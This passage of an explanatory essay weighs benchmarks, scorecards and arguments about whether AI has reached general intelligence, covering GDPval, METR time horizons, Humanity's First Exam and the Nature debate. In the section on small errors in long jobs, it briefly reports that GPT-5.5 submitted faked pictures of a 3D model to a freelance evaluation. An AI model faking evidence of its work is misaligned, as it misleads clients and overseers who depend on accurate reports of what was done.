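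An average win rate also does not show how bad the losses are. When experts re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 per cent of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic, which could mean insulting a customer or recommending fraud. An assistant that produced 20 documents a week and won 60 per cent of its comparisons would lose eight. At GPT-5's rates, two or three of those eight would be unusable, and about one a month would be catastrophic. Human professionals produce unusable work too, but the study did not measure how often.

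Someone therefore has to check everything, which changes the cost. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a product, and GPT-5 won outright only 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the task whenever GPT-5's version is worse, the average time is

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

a saving of about 11 per cent. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 per cent of comparisons, the expert would have finished sooner by never opening the model's work. A later model with a higher win rate saves much more, so these figures are a guide to how the calculation works rather than to what AI saves today.

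According to 新智元, Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per freelance project, while the other two models had a limit of $50. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $930 in computing, including the cost of failed attempts. The freelancers charged $633 on average. The actual computing cost may be well below $930, and AI prices tend to fall, but a business that wanted to replace the freelancers would need to know that cost, and the automation rate doesn't include it.

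The choice of tasks can raise or lower an AI's score. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people, which probably makes their test easier for AI. They also left out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. This probably makes the test harder, since programming is one of the things AI does best.

Leaked test items are a separate problem. Astra scored much lower on recent software flaws than on older ones, which shows why people worry about leaks. Mazeika and colleagues published only ten of their 240 projects, so a developer can't easily train a model on the rest. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a further private set, which can be used to check whether a model has merely memorised the public answers. The 220 GDPval tasks used for comparisons are also public. They have no single correct answer to memorise,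 but a developer can still train a model on them.

### Small errors in long jobs

A model can get most steps right and still fail at most long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake spoils it, a model that gets 95 per cent of steps right has about an 8 per cent chance of success (0.95 to the power of 50). At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 61 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

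Agents correct some of their errors. The next table is based on the assumption that an agent gets one more attempt each time it notices a mistake, with the same chance of success as before.

| Share of its mistakes the agent notices | 50-step job at 95% per step | 50-step job at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 61% |
| Half | 26% | 78% |
| Four fifths | 55% | 90% |
| All | 88% | Over 99% |

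Correction can therefore turn a hopeless agent into a useful one, but only if the agent detects its mistakes. An agent that detects four fifths of them and can retry without limit would raise its success rate only from 55 to 59 per cent, because the mistakes it misses stay in the work.

Agents can detect their mistakes more easily in some jobs than in others. A coding agent can run its code to find out whether it crashes, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Mistakes in documents are harder to detect. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long instruction to check its files before delivering them, the share of runs in which it inspected its own pages rose from 15 to 97 per cent. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, but serious formatting errors in its slides fell only from 86 to 64 per cent. Its win rate rose by five percentage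 points.

The new freelance results come from a similar arrangement. A second agent plays a demanding client, opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety thinks this is how a bigger budget produced better work. But if checking the work takes the same skill as doing it, an agent that lacks the skill will miss its own mistakes. When the centre tried using AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of one 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

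METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about 50 minutes for the best model in March 2025, and METR found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. But the tasks had to be under half an hour long for the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

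A five-hour horizon means that an AI has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task. That horizon does not carry over to every kind of work. Longer programming tasks are harder for AI, but according to 新智元, this pattern did not hold for the freelance projects.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on easy questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups, and the four questions in each group test the same skill with different details. A model answers every question several times, without tools.

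The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent on a stricter measure, the calculated rate at which a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. GPT-6 Astra fell from 96.8 to 83.4 per cent. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, at 92.4 per cent.

These results also test the two assumptions in the 50-step calculation. A model's failures on different questions in a group were close to independent, so its errors add up over a varied job roughly as the simple multiplication predicts. Its failures on repeated tries at the same question were not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time when given one try, and right at least once 97.9 per cent of the time when given four. It nearly always fails the same few questions, so another attempt rarely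 helps. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The people who tried the questions did best on pictures and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A weakness in vision counts against a system under the cognitive-profile definition of AGI, which includes vision as one of ten abilities, but it may hardly matter to someone who wants a contract drafted.

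The exam doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people, because the study has no human figure to compare with the models' 86 per cent. Nobody gave the human testers all four questions in a group, or asked them the same question again. Kelly and colleagues dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. On one question from each remaining group, people were right 90.8 per cent of the time, which is below the single-try score of all five leading models. If people's slips were independent, someone with that accuracy would get four such questions in a row right about 68 per cent of the time. Every question had also made at least one earlier model fail, so the exam contains more of AI's weak spots than ordinary use would.

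## Scorecards that combine many abilities into one verdict

A model can prove theorems but miscount the mugs in a picture, so its score on one benchmark does not show whether its abilities are general. Several groups of researchers have therefore drawn up scorecards, which rate a system on a list of abilities and sometimes add the ratings into a total. A scorecard's designers must choose the abilities and the tests, and decide how much a strength can make up for a weakness.

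### From levels to profiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) sorts systems by performance and breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's table, which puts the chess computer Deep Blue at level 4, but only as a narrow system. According to the online reference article *artificial general intelligence* (2026), the scheme grades autonomy separately, in five steps from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. Because DeepMind's scheme came without a list of tasks, two graders could put the same chatbot on different levels.

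Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more specific framework in March 2026. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several basic faculties. A system's result on each faculty is the percentage of adults in the human sample that it outperformed.

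Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but most adults would still fall short.

The paper illustrates its method with three hypothetical systems and does not profile a real one. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google opened a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to fill those gaps.

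### How the ten-ability score works

Hendrycks and colleagues had already scored two real models in October 2025. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory behind their list comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating digits are usually good at repeating words too, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

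One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and built their ten from the rest. They merged two kinds of knowledge into one ability and split the storage and retrieval of long-term memories into two.

The scorecard divides each ability's ten points among narrower skills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. A model earns full points for science if it gets top marks in the American Advanced Placement exams for two of physics, chemistry and biology. A score of four out of six on the essay section of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, is enough for full points in writing. In one fluency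 test, the model has a minute to list uses for a pencil and must do at least as well as a typical well-educated adult.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
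| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 were for vision and hearing. The scored version of GPT-4 could not process pictures or sound.

Some of the points depend on sharp thresholds. To earn the four points for not making things up, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a quiz of very specific facts, without searching the internet. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent. Read literally, the rule would give none of the four points to a successor that cut the rate to 6 per cent, although its users would notice a big improvement.

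The definition's official page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gary Marcus helped write the definition, but Forrester's analysts pointed out that he used a different list of tasks when he answered Jensen Huang.

### Why memory storage scored zero

Suppose a tester mentions on Monday that a Mrs Okafor keeps bees. On Wednesday, after two days of other work and in a new conversation, the tester asks who the beekeeper is. A colleague would probably remember, but a model whose training has ended and which starts each conversation afresh has no way to do so.

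To test memory storage, graders might show the model a film, a 3,000-word story or a phone number, or teach it a cipher with an invented name, and then ask about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. For a user's preferences, such as how to sign letters, they wait a week's worth. Hendrycks and colleagues require a new session and switch off external tools, because otherwise the model could reread the original text, which would test its working memory instead. Both models scored zero on every part.

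Developers work around the problem by giving the model a very long text, such as all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, and consider it too expensive and unwieldy for handling weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could probably close every other gap, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough, perhaps one that lets experience change the model itself.

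The notes that Astra can keep in Codex make this zero harder to interpret. The rules ban external tools, such as internet search, but it is unclear whether the ban covers notes that the model writes for itself. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, so on their approach an answer from the notes should count. Hendrycks and colleagues might treat the same answer as another contortion. Notes are better for recording facts, such as phone numbers, than practised skills, so graders would do better to test facts and skills separately than to argue about where the memory is.

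### Whether human abilities are the right list

Factor analysis identifies abilities from how people differ, and machines may not differ in the same way. A short test of repeating digits is informative about a person because people who do well on it tend to do well on other things. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. A test that indicates a wider ability in people may therefore show only how well a model does on that test.

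Hendrycks and colleagues reply that human beings are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also test many narrow skills separately, and recommend rewording questions to catch a model that has learned the answers. The appeal to human beings is a good defence of the list of abilities, since any definition that mentions human-level ability needs an account of what humans can do, but it is a weaker defence of the individual tests. Burnell and colleagues, who also start from human psychology, concede that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines may have faculties that people lack.

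Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues do cover some social skills, under headings such as reasoning and vision, but the lack of robust human comparisons is a problem. One of their sample tasks is to recall a list of 10 to 20 words after 48 hours with at least 90 per cent accuracy, which most adults would struggle to do. They acknowledge that a score of 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered everything the scorecard covers, which is more than a college degree requires. A system with a lower score could still match many educated adults.

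Aguilera Briones gives the definition partial credit for being hard to revise, because its supporters can't rewrite an established psychological theory to get the verdict they want. But they still choose how to adapt the tests, what to allow as memory, and how to weight and combine the results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), for example, draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with no such ability could score at most 50 per cent.

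Changing the weights of the original ten abilities makes less difference. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Without speed, GPT-5's total would be 60 per cent. Treating memory storage and retrieval as one ability would make the total 61, and counting storage twice would make it 52. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

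The weights are also less equal than they look. Four of the ten points for working memory are for visual tasks, and several speed tests need vision or hearing. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they got the puzzles as text, and that enlarging a logic puzzle could make a model fail it. GPT-5 may therefore have lost some of its reasoning points because of weak visual processing, which the scorecard already penalizes separately.

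### How the combining rule changes the result

Imagine one system that scores 90 per cent on eight abilities and 5 per cent on the other two, and another that scores 60 per cent on all ten. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, gives the uneven system

(8 × 90 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10 = 73 per cent.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(90⁸ × 5²)^(1/10) ≈ 50 per cent.

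| Combining rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 60% |
| Harmonic mean | 20% | 60% |
| Minimum | 5% | 60% |

The uneven system ranks higher under the first rule and lower under the other three. Two people who both set the bar for AGI at 70 per cent could therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether it had arrived, because they combined the scores by different rules.

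Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. All four rules in the table belong to one family. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the general formula is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1 and approaches the lowest ability score as p falls further. Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27 per cent to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (the published figure is 57) to 24.

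These lower figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, however good the other scores are. To avoid this, he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, and gets a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. If he had used a hundredth of full marks, the geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent and his overall measure about 36 per cent. Hardly any test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so his overall figure of 24 per cent is much less exact than it looks.

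Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on different scales can be close by chance, and these would not be close if he had used the larger substitute for zero.

He also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 per cent to 19. The main cause is a zero for adaptation, which is worth one point out of ten and whose only example is a card-sorting test. A zero is more likely to come from some quirk of the task when the test is narrow, and under a strict rule that quirk can dominate the result.

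Fourati is right that some weaknesses can't be offset. Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They say a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. But a rule that scores a system by its weakest ability would also deny general intelligence to people who plainly have it, such as a blind mathematician, who would score zero. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter rule, which takes a system's worst result in each group of abilities and requires every group to reach a threshold.

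All these rules agree when a system must get full marks on every ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues require, because any weakness on the list would bring the average below 100 per cent. The choice of rule matters for lower pass marks and for claims that a model is "halfway to AGI". Khoja's forecast uses a pass mark of 95 per cent. A system with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on memory storage would score 95 by the arithmetic mean but only 93 by the geometric mean. Khoja gave even odds that a system would reach 95 per cent by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

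### Astra and the older tests of intelligence

The AGI Society published the widest comparison for Astra on 10 September 2026. It compares the model with proposals collected in a 2020 survey from the society's research field, as well as with newer benchmarks. Some of the older proposals are closer to everyday life than most benchmarks. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether a machine can do ordinary paid jobs, and the Robot Student Test measures whether it can take a university course as a student would.

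Astra had direct results for only part of this list. ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had reported its own scores for mathematics, computer use, coding and professional work. The society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. It also lists established measures for robots and self-driving cars, but does not name either among the fields in which Astra had been evaluated.

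The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, as it does for Turing's imitation game. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers can't explain from its design. Evidence from an earlier model carries over less easily for this test than for the imitation game, because passing depends on what the designers of a particular system can explain.

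The society itself points out that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and this also limits what anyone could do with its table. Suppose a system had passed six out of ten tests, failed one and never taken the other three. Its score would be 60 per cent if the missing tests counted as failures and 86 per cent if they were left out, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could report different scores from the same accurate results.

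### Who could run a scorecard

A grader needs more access to a model than most benchmarks require. The developer has to keep the same version available throughout a memory test and explain what the system carries over between conversations. Developers have this access themselves, but they also have a stake in the result. The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues ask for would matter for their own framework too, because their employer sells models that compete with those the framework would grade.

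The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, is not one of the big model developers, but its definition leaves a lot to the grader's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce different scores and leave readers to decide which are reasonable. This openness lets outsiders check a result, but the method would be a poor way to settle a dispute with money at stake unless several graders scored the same model without seeing one another's scores.

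ARC Prize has shown that a foundation can test a leading model with more than one harness, publish the differences and decline to call the result AGI. But it did this for only one kind of task, and it received the OpenAI model's private reasoning in a form it could not read. A grader with no more access than that might see a model remember a detail, such as Mrs Okafor's bees, without knowing how the model did it.

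A scorecard would be most credible if separate groups shared the work. Psychologists with no stake in the result could recruit the human sample, and another group could write the tasks and keep them private. Before anyone saw a score, both groups could set the weights, the rule for combining scores and the treatment of missing tests. The developer would supply the model and agree in advance to let the graders publish whatever they found. But developers don't have to agree to this, and outsiders can't score a model that is only available inside the company.

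## The argument that current systems already have general intelligence, and the replies

Even with a complete scorecard, someone has to decide how much ability counts as general intelligence. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that the best language models already qualified. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science, wrote *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their paper is the strongest academic case that AGI exists, and it doesn't depend on any single test or product.

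### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues first define a generally intelligent system informally, as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes this definition and their fuller one, which requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Human beings, as the clear cases of general intelligence, set the standard for how much is sufficient.

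They then drop requirements that people don't meet either. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, they think a system can be generally intelligent even if it makes mistakes, can't do some cognitive tasks, thinks differently from people and isn't superintelligent. Few physicists could translate Persian poetry, for example, but nobody doubts their intelligence for that reason.

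People judge a new coworker's intelligence by what she says and does, without looking inside her head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation good enough for a Turing test. The middle tier, expert performance, includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that AGI can't require the third because hardly any people reach it. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

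The appeal to consistency is the best part of this argument, since anyone who demands more of a machine than of a person should be able to say why. A good reason is that an olympiad medallist can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation, while GPT-5's uneven scores show that nobody can assume this of a model. A fair judge therefore has to test more of a model's abilities directly.

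The Turing test is even weaker evidence. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. Since a machine can't be more human than a person, the judges were responding to something else, such as a chatty manner.

### Learning and reliability

Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as the gaps between today's systems and AGI. In January 2026 he had said that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

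Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand instant learning, which no person can do. That is a fair objection to an excessive demand, but Hassabis is asking for learning that lasts. The case of Henry Molaison supports their position better. After brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form new lasting memories of facts or events, yet psychologists measured his intelligence as normal. He also depended on care from others for the rest of his life. A system with the same disability could count as generally intelligent in the ordinary sense and still be unable to hold most jobs, which matters a great deal under OpenAI's Charter.

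Notes like those Astra keeps in Codex are only a partial substitute for lasting learning. For each limit of this kind, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) examines whether developers can remove it within the current design of language models or whether that design makes it unavoidable. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer will affect how soon the gap closes, but not whether a model has the ability today.

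A related complaint is about how much data models need. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) contrasts people, who generalise from a few examples, with language models, which may store a huge collection of special cases instead of compact abstract ideas. Joscha Bach made much the same objection to Musser. Chen and colleagues treat efficiency as something intelligence may produce, while François Chollet treats it as what intelligence consists of, so they could accept every measurement of Astra and still disagree about whether it is intelligent enough.

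*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, expands their short reply in *Nature* and concentrates on reliability. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when told in the input that the matter was uncertain. The paper also cites medical tests in which models kept answering correctly without key inputs, which suggests that they hadn't been using those inputs.

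Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and still make important contributions. This rebuts the idea that any error rules out intelligence, but it doesn't address the news experiment, where the problem was that the models didn't hesitate when people did. Both studies date from 2025. Newer models are more accurate, though Humanity's First Exam found that even the best are not fully consistent.

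### Bodies, goals and long jobs

Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* argues that a thinking machine without a body is a fantasy, because a brain stops working outside a body. In reply, Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking fell ill as an adult, after he had learned about the world with a working body. His case shows that someone can express great intelligence through text alone, but not that a mind could develop that way.

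Language models are the best evidence on whether thought requires a body. They developed without bodies, from text and other data, and can now write working programs and prove theorems, which would be hard to explain if all thought required a body. Some of what people know may still require one, but that counts against a declaration that AGI has arrived only if its definition of AGI includes physical tasks.

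Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work. The philosophers Goddu, Noë and Thompson go further, arguing that a model knows nothing because it performs no tasks of its own. They write that "Models are tools, not agents" in a reply quoted by Daily Philosophy.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, raised a similar objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. A reinforcement learning system tries things and learns from the rewards. Sutton argued that a language model instead imitates what people would say, and has no goal that would let it learn from the world whether it was right. Developers now reward models during training for correct answers and working code, which gives the models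 something like a goal. But that learning stops when training ends, so Sutton's objection still applies to a model in ordinary use.

Johnson says that Chen and colleagues think greater autonomy does not make a system more intelligent, although it makes responsible design more urgent. An adviser who speaks only when asked can still be very clever. This reply works for their own definition but not for the Charter's, which requires autonomy.

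The evidence on long jobs is mixed. OpenAI's agents worked for days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but Claude Fable 5 failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where mistakes are harder to detect than in a formal proof.

### Imitation and understanding

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Johnson describes a version of this objection in which such models must fail on truly new problems, but they don't. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci, an Italian critic of the *Nature* article, begins a summary of its argument with the models' success on new mathematical problems. The evidence for that success has become much stronger since February. Vannacci, who also wrote a letter to *Nature*, objects instead that human minds and language models aren't directly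 comparable. If so, showing that a model falls short of the human level would be as hard as showing that it has reached it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it through imitation gains much broader abilities. Musser points out that people are different, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still do maths and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in a language model. His account is plausible, but Bergen admits that nobody has a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged.

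Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then do this with photographs they had never seen. That didn't mean they could reason flexibly about anything else. The comparison is a good warning against relying on one task, but it gets weaker as the tasks become more varied. It would be much harder to dismiss a pigeon that could also follow a new sorting rule after one explanation and then write a program to apply it.

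Feser thinks no list of tasks could show that a system is intelligent. He objects that Chen and colleagues define intelligence by "cognitive" tasks without saying what "cognitive" means, and that the definition is circular if the word means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks the definition is too broad, because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. In his view, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, and so he compares improving an AI to making a conjuror's trick more convincing.

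Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. The objection about meaning is harder to answer, but it is hard to limit to machines. A neuron responds to chemical signals rather than to meanings, so Feser needs a further argument for why people understand anything, and he makes it in a separate book. A commenter on his post asked whether there was any behaviour computers would never manage, and the post doesn't name one. His denial that AI is intelligent is therefore compatible with any test result, including success at every job people do.

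*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends an even stronger claim, that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics can't adequately model. But Chen and colleagues claim only that the models perform well enough, which doesn't require anyone to have modelled a human mind. The essay also cites audits of benchmark methods as a reason to distrust high scores. Benchmark answers can leak into the training data, but leakage can't explain a model's proof of an open problem if nobody had found a proof before.

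### Original discovery

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark. Language models had solved some of the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues objected, citing Terence Tao and other mathematicians, that the models had mainly searched through existing techniques and recombined them quickly. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

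AI's 2026 solution to Navier–Stokes was new. Mathematicians had failed for generations to solve the problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Experts had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve any of the seven by 2040. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave this an 81 per cent chance, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Astra's results on prime numbers were also new.

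The claim that AI can't make important discoveries is therefore false, at least in mathematics. Critics can still ask whether a system has produced a new kind of idea or a clever combination of old ones. Human mathematicians also often combine known methods, so a combination can be a real discovery. Hassabis's "Einstein test" would require a new kind of idea.

These discoveries also expose a problem with the three tiers in the *Nature* article, because reaching the highest tier in one field is not enough to show that a system is generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues describe the tiers as increasingly demanding evidence, which suggests that a system at the top must already have every ability below. But AI has now made discoveries that very few people could make, while still lacking, as Hassabis points out, ordinary human abilities such as lasting learning.

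### Two reasons to reject the question

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that general intelligence exists. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, and argues that humans are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they rarely notice the problems they can't solve. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Chen and colleagues agree with Hassabis on this point, although they disagree with him about whether AGI exists. They point out that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but that this is no reason to deny that people have general intelligence.

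The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless", but he exempts *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists use to describe how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have largely ignored the research on *g*, since it contains a definition of general intelligence. But that definition comes from tests of people, so it may not suit machines.

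*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects more mildly that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so current systems have it in one sense but not in another. The post also criticises the move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of Commander Data from *Star Trek*. This criticism is good because "AGI" in a headline can make a modest claim about competence in many fields sound like the announcement of a superhuman machine.

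If LeCun and Pinker are right, nobody can truthfully say that AGI has arrived or, as Hassabis does, that it is a few years away. People can still ask how well a particular system does a particular range of tasks.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the question for a different reason. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay they published soon after Tyler Cowen declared o3 to be AGI, they argue that an event as momentous as the arrival of AGI should be obvious when it happens, as the first nuclear explosion was. A capable AI system changes little on its first day, because businesses have to find uses for it, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators, which can take decades. A government or company therefore learns little about what to do next from hearing that AGI has arrived.

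This argument also weakens one of the sceptics' points, because if new technology spreads slowly, we would expect disappointing economic figures in the early years even of a true AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns from using it. They find such figures difficult to reconcile with general intelligence.

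Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker in fields where an AI system can deliver a finished result without anyone reorganising a business. Mathematics is the clearest example. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, autumn 2026) surveys graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about their careers, their use of AI and the long-term health of their field. These researchers have to make career decisions now, whatever happens to productivity in the wider economy. Even so, what matters to them is how well AI systems do mathematics, whether or not anyone calls those systems AGI.

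### Disagreements about facts and about the word

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a simple way to tell whether people are arguing about a word, which is to forbid the word and see what they still disagree about. If Hassabis and Chen couldn't say "AGI" or "general intelligence", they would have much less to argue about, because both could say that today's models solve expert problems and forget what they learn after training. Chen and Marcus would still disagree about how well the models' abilities hold up in unfamiliar conditions, but experiments can settle that. Feser and Chen would still disagree about what understanding is, which no experiment on a language model could settle.

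| Objection | What tests can establish | What depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning | Whether a model keeps a new skill for weeks | Whether a mind with amnesia counts |
| Unreliable | How its errors compare with people's | How many errors are too many |
| No body | How well it controls a robot | Whether physical tasks count |
| Weak autonomy | Which long jobs it finishes without help | Whether it must choose its own goals |
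| Only imitation | How it does on unfamiliar problems | Whether good performance is enough |
| No discovery | What it has found, and with how much help | Whether AGI must do what most people can't |

The definition of AGI can still be worth disputing. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and that a company's definition tends to reflect the features of its own model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term, and prefer a tradition that includes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition doesn't say how wide the range must be, so adopting it wouldn't settle the dispute either.

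### What researchers and the public believe

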